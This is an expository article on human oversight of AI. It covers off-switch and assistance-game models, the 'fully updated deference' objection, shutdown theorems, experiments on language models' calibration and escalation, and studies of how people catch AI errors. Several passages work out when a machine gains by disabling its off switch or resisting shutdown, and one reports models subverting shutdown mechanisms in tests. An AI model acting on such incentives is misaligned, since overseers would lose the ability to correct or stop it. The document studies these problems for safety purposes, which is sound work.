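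Most cases lie between these extremes. In one example, a machine has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
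|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This works better because running legacy code on the wrong version does little damage, and the person can still prevent the serious crash by refusing to run modern code on version 1.0.

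The second plan works partly because the person can now infer from a request for approval that the code is modern, since the machine would otherwise have run it without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a related case with penalties for asking and for overseeing. In that case, a machine that asks about everything does worse than one that asks only when risk is high, because the person cannot tell high risk from low risk and may stop a good proposal.

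A machine does not always defer more to a better-informed person. Garber and colleagues describe a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to wait for approval every time. When the person sees the full number, the best plan is for it to wait for one type of code and run the other immediately. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine asks for approval only half as often. An organisation that measures oversight by the number of approval requests would therefore conclude that oversight had worsened.

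The lender's officer should therefore have sources of information that the software lacks. An officer who reads only the same file can still help if the software reads it badly, but the model excludes this possibility because it assumes that both sides reason perfectly.

### When nothing is left to learn

A machine that learns from a person over many decisions can come to need them less. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a machine a series of orders. The machine uses these orders to infer what the person values, then either obeys or does what it estimates to be better. The paper proves that the best possible machine always obeys only if the person never gives a poor order. In simulations with a fallible person, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was the best choice.

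The same process leads to a well-known objection to relying on uncertainty, called "fully updated deference". *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first stated the objection. The objection concerns a machine that is unsure of its true goal and accepts shutdown because people know more about that goal. The machine would do better to learn what they know by observing them and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown earlier, while it is still uncertain.

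Suppose that in the first worked example the machine can disable the switch, study the person, and find out for certain whether the action is good. It then acts in the 80% of cases where the action is good and stays off in the rest, for an average payoff of 8, compared with 7.4 if it waits for a person who errs 5% of the time. The machine gains by avoiding oversight even though it starts out just as uncertain as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about U in their game, and that other sources could give the machine a reason to disable the switch.

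*Problem of fully updated deference* also examines possible repairs. Designers could try to make the machine believe that human behaviour reveals little about its goal, but then it would have less reason to expect people to serve that goal well after a shutdown. They could instead give it doubts that no observation can resolve, but it would then average over those doubts and act as if it had a fixed goal.

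*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes Russell and Yudkowsky debating the objection. Russell replies that a machine starting with weak assumptions would narrow them gradually, and meanwhile act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action, so the machine would have reason to ask the person about that too, unless observing were guaranteed to be harmless. He thinks the machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better alternative a probability of zero. If it learned a slightly wrong goal that still delivered 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would probably be better off than if they relied on their own efforts.

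Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop investigating when more evidence is not worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on a goal far from human values. He thinks that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does the right thing without letting anyone stop it, and that if the programmers had left out a line, the machine would not let them add it.

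According to the article, Yudkowsky and Russell mainly disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that uncertainty alone keeps a machine correctable. Russell mostly argues in reply that the machine would no longer need correction once it had finished learning. Whether it would depends on the assumptions it started with, and people cannot verify those assumptions from the high confidence it reports afterward.

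### Errors in the machine's model

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from their behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can remove the machine's incentive to obey. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the machine assigns +54 to the outcome worth −50. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it assigns both possible outcomes a higher value than the safe action.

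The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. Since no result exceeds 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine is still uncertain about what the person values, but the same action is best under every possibility it considers.

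Milli and colleagues found a less extreme form of this problem. When their simulated machine lacked some of the features that mattered to the person, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that always followed orders. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. They suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. Frequent disagreement indicates that its model is missing something, so it should keep obeying after the trial. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results for machines with missing features.

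That check can fail as well. Carey describes a machine that treats two different actions as one. It would seem to predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial, then carry out the worse action every time. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues regard ignoring a mistaken shutdown command as a feature, while Carey regards it as a bug. Milli and colleagues still recommend that machines err on the side of obedience for now, because the machines' models of people are almost certainly wrong.

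Formal guarantees for this kind of machine tend to require conditions that are hard to meet. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL-type machine will never stay on when a vigilant person would ask it to shut down, but the proof assumes, among other things, that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine has all of the person's observations.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

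Carey's alternative is a small, separate program that carries out shutdown commands and is simple enough that engineers can verify it. In the example with the sign error, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the command works, large losses are possible again.

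Designers could instead change the machine's rewards, but a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut down, so it produces nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would have earned by continuing is meant to make it indifferent to being shut down. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the shutdown command slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoidance brings even a trivial benefit, such as freeing the button's hardware for another use.

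*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a related result that the philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches by a different route. He considers an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed to what it expects when it is, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself.

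The theorem applies only if the agent has a preference in one direction or the other. Thornley proposes building agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls this the leading proposal in the literature. An incomplete preference differs from indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two careers would choose whichever one paid a pound more, whereas someone who cannot rank them usually still could not rank them after such a raise. An agent that cannot rank shutdown against continued operation might therefore withstand the small inducements that defeat Carey's version of indifference. Since this design does not rely on the person knowing more than the machine, further learning would not by itself remove the reason to accept shutdown. The remaining difficulty is building an agent with these preferences and making sure that it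 keeps them.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person whose preferences it does not fully know. The machine must shut down safely when told to, neither block nor cause the command, and otherwise pursue its goals effectively. The last requirement rules out the easy solution of a machine that is always off.

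### Applying the models to trained systems

These results describe agents that calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. Developers instead adjust a large language model until its outputs score well in training, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell accepts the difficulty for systems based on deep learning but notes that other kinds exist, and future systems may combine them. A language model that reports 80% confidence may therefore have none of the incentives of the machine in the game.

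The pessimistic theorems also do not predict what a particular system will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection to related work by Turner and colleagues, who prove that in certain environments most possible goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Their result is of little help in predicting how a system with one particular goal will behave. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites some behavioural evidence from tests in simple environments, where some language models occasionally subverted shutdown mechanisms before finishing a task. This behaviour could have several causes, including habits acquired in training, so it does not confirm the reasoning in the theoretical models.

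The models are more useful for examining what a training score rewards. Suppose developers give a system 10 points for each task it finishes and none for a task that a person stops, with no deduction for harm. If the person stops a share v of the tasks, waiting for the person's decision earns an average of 10(1 − v) points per task, while bypassing the person earns 10. Each time the person stops a task, the score is lower than it would have been, even if stopping was justified and however well the system reports its uncertainty. Deducting 30 points for a harmful action, so that finishing it scores −20, restores the payoffs of the first worked example, but only for harms that the developers can detect and score.

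*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a machine that learns when to act alone and when to ask. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns, with no built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the person always reviews a request and either permits the action or shuts the machine down. Deference learned this way depends on context, so developers have to test whether it persists when the cases or the reviewers change.

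## Experiments on how well AI models judge their own reliability

Sending a system's low-confidence decisions to a human protects people only if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong. Researchers have tested language models for this since at least 2022, first on quiz questions and later on programming tasks that take dozens of steps. Results differ so much between models and tasks that a finding about one model is weak evidence about another.

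### Early tests on questions with known answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models built by the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell significantly.

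For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. Across trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming, these probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. They were more useful when the model could also see several of its other attempts at the same question, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

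The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. When a model trained only on trivia was given arithmetic and programming problems, which was a distribution shift, its predictions still distinguished to some extent between problems it would solve and problems it wouldn't, but the percentages were badly calibrated.

As a partial check on whether such a model learns only which questions are hard for everybody, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so at least part of what each had learned was specific to itself.

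### Predicting success on programming tasks

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes defining an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed. Many routes can lead to a solution, so there is often no single correct step to be confident about.

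*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on how well models forecast their own success. In the first, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models did not generally forecast better, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend in that direction.

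In the second experiment, a model could accept or decline each of nine contracts in turn, earning $1 for a solved task and losing $1 for a failed one. It saw how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the gain came from greater caution. All the models chose more or less rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, which reduced their earnings.

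In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each action. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. In the first two experiments, the researchers had switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer, because a model could use it to solve a short task before giving its "advance" estimate. In the third, they left it on for four models, which forecast no better than the others.

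In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks that on average required changes to 107 lines of code in about four files. One copy of a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code). Another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the patch worked.

| Model | Predicted success, after seeing the patch | Actual success | AUROC before any work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
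|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Copies that saw only the task and the existing code were slightly better at telling successes from failures than copies that also saw the finished patch. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, though all three models showed the same pattern. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes a copy more confident. In one case where the patch failed, a copy asked before the work gave a 45% chance of success and named the detail that was likely to go wrong, while another copy that had seen the tidy patch gave 82%.

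The researchers also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Confidence fell in 97% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, not far from its true success rate of 27%, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Barkan and colleagues had found that confidence rose in the Claude Sonnet models, which were forecasting their own work as they did it. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the model, or on whether the forecaster is also doing the task.

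Waiting for a late estimate also risks letting the agent take an irreversible step first. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice of when to ask for help as a problem of when to stop waiting. More steps may produce more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but handing over to a human is most valuable before any irreversible step. Waiting gains little if the agent's confidence is no more informative halfway through a task than at the start, as with GPT-5.2-Codex.

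### More recent models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics between August 12 and September 1, 2026. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations, and to include only those it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They then removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, compared with about 54 expected from its own estimates.

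| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) to which it had given a chance of 75% or more, and 7% of the other 70. Several of the nine solutions used closely related arguments, so they provide less evidence than nine independent solutions would. Most of the failures were also easy to see because the model did not produce a proof, whereas a lender has more to fear from a wrong answer that looks finished.

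*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports figures on errors of that kind. It compares stated confidence with accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on two versions of a question-answering test, one "clean" and one with buried evidence. The table applies the lender's 90% threshold to those results.

| Model and version | Answers | Escalated (below 90%) | Errors among the escalated | Unflagged errors |
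|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 123 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 123 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 123 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 118 | 37 | 14 | 9 |

The two models were about equally accurate when the evidence was buried, at 79% and 81%. But a reviewer who read only the escalated answers would have found 14 of Claude Fable 5's 23 errors and four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26. An organisation that chose between the models on accuracy alone would not know that escalation works tolerably with Claude Fable 5 and hardly at all with GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the threshold might help with GPT-5.6 Sol, but its stated confidence on the clean version already averaged 98.5%, which leaves little room for a higher threshold.

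Smaller models tend to be worse at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' forecasts of their success on two sets of tasks that they perform by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

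The most favourable recent result comes from trivia questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to answer 99 questions and give a confidence figure with each answer. With no special training, Claude reached an AUROC of 0.937 and DeepSeek 0.956. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these figures are rough. Still, they are far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for confidence estimates made before or after software tasks. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task, but a manager would be unwise to treat a good score on short factual questions as evidence about long jobs.

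Meyer and colleagues also checked the answer key by hand and found seven right answers marked wrong, four from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so other studies may overstate it somewhat, though faulty keys are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points.

### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer, using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers first made each model choose one of four answers and recorded its confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. For GPT-4o, first-round confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question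 difficulty.

To test whether confidence causes abstention rather than only predicting it, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal activity they could change. They calculated the difference between its average activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. Changes in the model's confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and changes in how it turned confidence into a decision accounted for about a quarter.

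This is the best evidence so far that a language model's confidence affects its behaviour. It also shows that this link can easily mislead, because pushing the model towards high confidence gave it no new facts. The share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Training that raises a model's confidence without improving its knowledge could likewise make it escalate less often.

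When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. Yet confidence scores extracted from GPT-4o's probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a program that answered the 434 questions with the highest scores, the same number GPT-4o answered, would be right on about 94% of them. An organisation with access to a model's probabilities may therefore do better to apply a confidence threshold itself than to let the model choose when to abstain.

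Models also differ in how much confidence they require before acting on a prediction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, including loan approvals, hotel cancellations and whether a comment was toxic, and then to act on each prediction or escalate it. They told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the fitted trend implies they would escalate most cases even when the rule was always right.

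None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic test did not say what an error or a review would cost. But a lender that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would sharply reduce the number of files its officer sees, without anyone deciding to. Barkan and colleagues found more sensible choices in their contract experiment, which stated the payoffs. Stating the cost is not always enough, however. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a review, the share of correct escalation decisions rose only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Cost information and extended reasoning together raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

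DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the information about accuracy and inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages hid large errors on individual types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its actual 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low in lending to 27 points too high in content moderation.

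### Errors that confidence does not register

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) had four older, fairly small open models (7 to 15 billion parameters) solve mathematics problems step by step and state their confidence after each step. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first mistake in 2,017 faulty solutions. At that step, the models' average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more on 8.7% of the mistakes for Llama-3.1-8B and on less than 2% for each of the others. The AUROC for separating faulty steps from sound ones was between 0.50 and 0.56.

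The contrast with the trivia results may come from the age of the models, the kind of question, or when the models reported their confidence. A model that reports its confidence in the middle of a derivation is judging text it is still writing, rather than a finished short answer. Theron's results do not show which of these factors matters most, but they are a reason to be wary of designs in which an agent stops and calls a person as soon as its own confidence drops.

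*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and internal confidence of 30 open models. For multiple-choice tasks, internal confidence was the probability the model had assigned to its chosen answer. The average correlation between the two across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Models with extra training to follow instructions, the kind most people use, stated their confidence less accurately than models without it. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability.

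The stated figure may still be informative when the correlation is low. The internal probability is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, and Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for it. Both seem to reflect part of a richer internal state. Measured confidence also depends on how the question is worded, which makes it harder to set a threshold. When Meyer and colleagues asked their models about the same fixed answers in differently worded but equivalent ways, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone.

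In the same trivia test, agreement with three further attempts predicted whether an answer was correct less well than stated confidence did. The AUROC for agreement was 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. All three further attempts repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Liu and colleagues cite related work in which models gave false answers with high certainty, and this held across models and tasks.

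### Recalibration and prompts that look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes and uses it to convert each stated probability into one closer to the observed success rate. They measured the result by expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping forecasts of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. For GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing finished patches, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.01 after the correction.

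Recalibration cannot change the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With discrimination this poor, calibrated probabilities mostly lie close to the average success rate of 35%, and a threshold of 75% would send nearly every patch to a person. The organisation would no longer be misled, which matters a lot, but it would save little review work. Recalibration is more useful where the ranking is good, as it was for GPT-4o on factual questions.

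Changing the prompt can improve the ranking itself. In a variant of their test, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, a standard reviewer had given a confidence of 85% to a one-line addition to a library catalogue. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later part of the program would drop the new field, and gave 25% to the patch, which did fail. Across all three models, the share of failed patches given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

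For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so recalibration would have worked better. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the prompt lowered them more for bad patches, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Average overconfidence remained between 20 and 40 points, and the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering a model's stated confidence can also do harm. Theron replaced the models' stated confidence at the point of error with a figure of 10%, and they corrected themselves 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the inserted figure was 95%. But when the 10% figure was placed after a sound step, models abandoned valid reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 23 percentage points. Inserting a low figure therefore helps only where something else has already found the error.

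### Training a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy figure in the prompt, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice almost every time, with errors costing from two to fifty times as much as a review. It also did so with new wordings and with film recommendations, which were not in its training.

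When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the share of right choices on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. Even that overstates how well the model could still judge when to escalate, because it did the same calculation with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Any figure in that range leads the model to escalate if an error is as bad as 50 reviews (a threshold of 98%), which is nearly always right, and to act if an error is as bad as two reviews (a threshold of 50%), which is usually right. When an error is as bad as four reviews, the threshold is 75%, so the choice depends on which figure the model invents, and it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

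The training had taught the model the escalation rule but not how accurate its own predictions were. The training is still useful because an organisation can often supply accuracy figures for each type of case from its own records. For example, a lender could inform the software that 82% of its predictions for self-employed applicants were right last year. The software would then apply the rule well to each type of case, but it could not identify the self-employed applicants for whom its predictions were wrong.

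The question-by-question training that Kadavath and colleagues tried targets that missing ability, but people would need to recheck the percentages it produces whenever the material changed.

### A second model as checker

An organisation could also have a different model check each decision and call a person only when the two disagree. This would work well if models failed on different cases. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to forecast, before any work began, whether tasks would succeed. All three made the same forecast on 87% of tasks, and were right on 13% of those. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between overconfident models is therefore a poor reason to skip a review.

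The same study had models review each other's patches in 25 cases. GPT-5.2-Codex gave lower estimates for Gemini 3 Pro's patches than for its own, but its AUROC on them was 0.39, which is below chance. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches an average of 91%, more than it gave its own. The sample is too small to rank the pairs, but neither model looks like an effective safeguard against the other's mistakes.

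Checkers can do much better when they have something independent to check against. Before using Claude Opus 5.5 to find errors, Theron tested it on 200 solutions to mathematics problems. The model identified the exact first mistake in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and correctly passed 97 of 100 sound ones. But it had a reference solution to check against, and a lender has nothing equivalent when it decides on a loan.

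An AI model can check claims poorly even when it has good source material. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims from DeepSeek Flash with the subjects' Wikipedia articles. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers read those 20 and found that only five were. This is a respectable way to narrow down what people should read, but the model was wrong too often for its judgments of contradiction to be treated as final. The researchers did not read every claim the model had passed, so the number of contradicted claims it missed is unknown.

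### Changed cases and wrongly specified goals

All these remedies rely on past cases in some way. Platt scaling needs old outcomes, the trained Qwen model needs a measured accuracy figure, and the case for a bug-hunting prompt rests on researchers' evidence that it helps on similar work. After a distribution shift, evidence from those cases may no longer apply. The model itself can also change. Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the versions they tested, because a supplier's update may alter both the answers and the calibration. The large differences that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found within families of models suggest that this caution is justified.

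A wrongly specified goal is harder still, because a system can pursue it with confidence that is accurate by its own standard. In the mathematics experiment, two of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's apparent successes exploited missing conditions in the written problems. One problem allowed a quantity to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real constraint. The answers were correct for the problems as written but useless for the ones mathematicians had meant to pose. A program that checks proofs line by line accepted them, as did an automated comparison in which one model translated the formal statements back into English and another looked for discrepancies with the source. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both answers from the nine.

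A lender can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In the loan data that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used, the "right" answer is whatever the original lender decided. Software could learn to reproduce those decisions almost perfectly, and report perfectly calibrated confidence in doing so, even if the lender had been refusing good applicants because of where they lived. Its confidence would be highest where the lender had been most consistent, so those refusals would be among the least likely to reach the loan officer.

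## Experiments on how well people catch a system's errors

Full review and spot checks both depend on people recognising the unflagged errors they see. Researchers have tested how well doctors, bank and personnel staff, and paid online participants do this. People with AI help mostly do better than people without it, but they miss many of the system's mistakes and sometimes abandon a right answer because the system gives a different one.

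### A heart-sound test with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. An AI system recommended an answer for every recording, and the instructions said it had been 96% accurate in earlier validation.

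The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the system became less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which gave participants a second sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

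Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first judged the recording alone, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. This procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to counter automation bias by making people think before they see the machine's answer. It also measures their unaided accuracy, which did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, however, people were less accurate with the AI than without it, so they were changing right answers to the machine's wrong ones.

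Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that gap is about 1.75 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm, but the experiment does not support the idea that it reliably protects against a failing system.

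Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell over the blocks, although those judgements stayed about as accurate. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Someone who believes that an AI is right 96% of the time can reasonably take a disagreement as a sign of their own mistake, but this makes it harder for them to notice when the AI breaks.

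The experiment was small and artificial. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the last block changed two things at once. Participants could not see a patient or any other clinical information, either of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. In other ways the task was easier than real oversight, because participants had no time pressure and half of the recommendations were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system with that error rate.

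### Beating the AI, and not falling below the person

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of whether oversight has worked. The first is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is whether they do at least as well as the person alone. Their data show that the two tests can give different results. In the first block, the pair scored 81% and the AI alone 90%, so human involvement lowered accuracy. In the last block, the pair easily beat an AI that was never right, but did worse than people had done unaided.

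More commonly, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as in a study of heart scans. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans, half of them from patients with a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists caught 79.4% without it and 83.8% with it, a gain that could be due to chance. Most of their errors were in a form of the disease that is hard to recognise from the usual pressure measurements, and these errors persisted even though the AI had pointed to the right diagnosis. The AI also wrongly flagged 18 of 50 moderate cases. The researchers developed the software, and their affiliations include a company, Echo IQ.

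*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses two further examples from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. The same kind of participants used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with an AI that was equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Beats the AI alone? | At least as good as the person alone? |
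|---|---|---|---|---|---|
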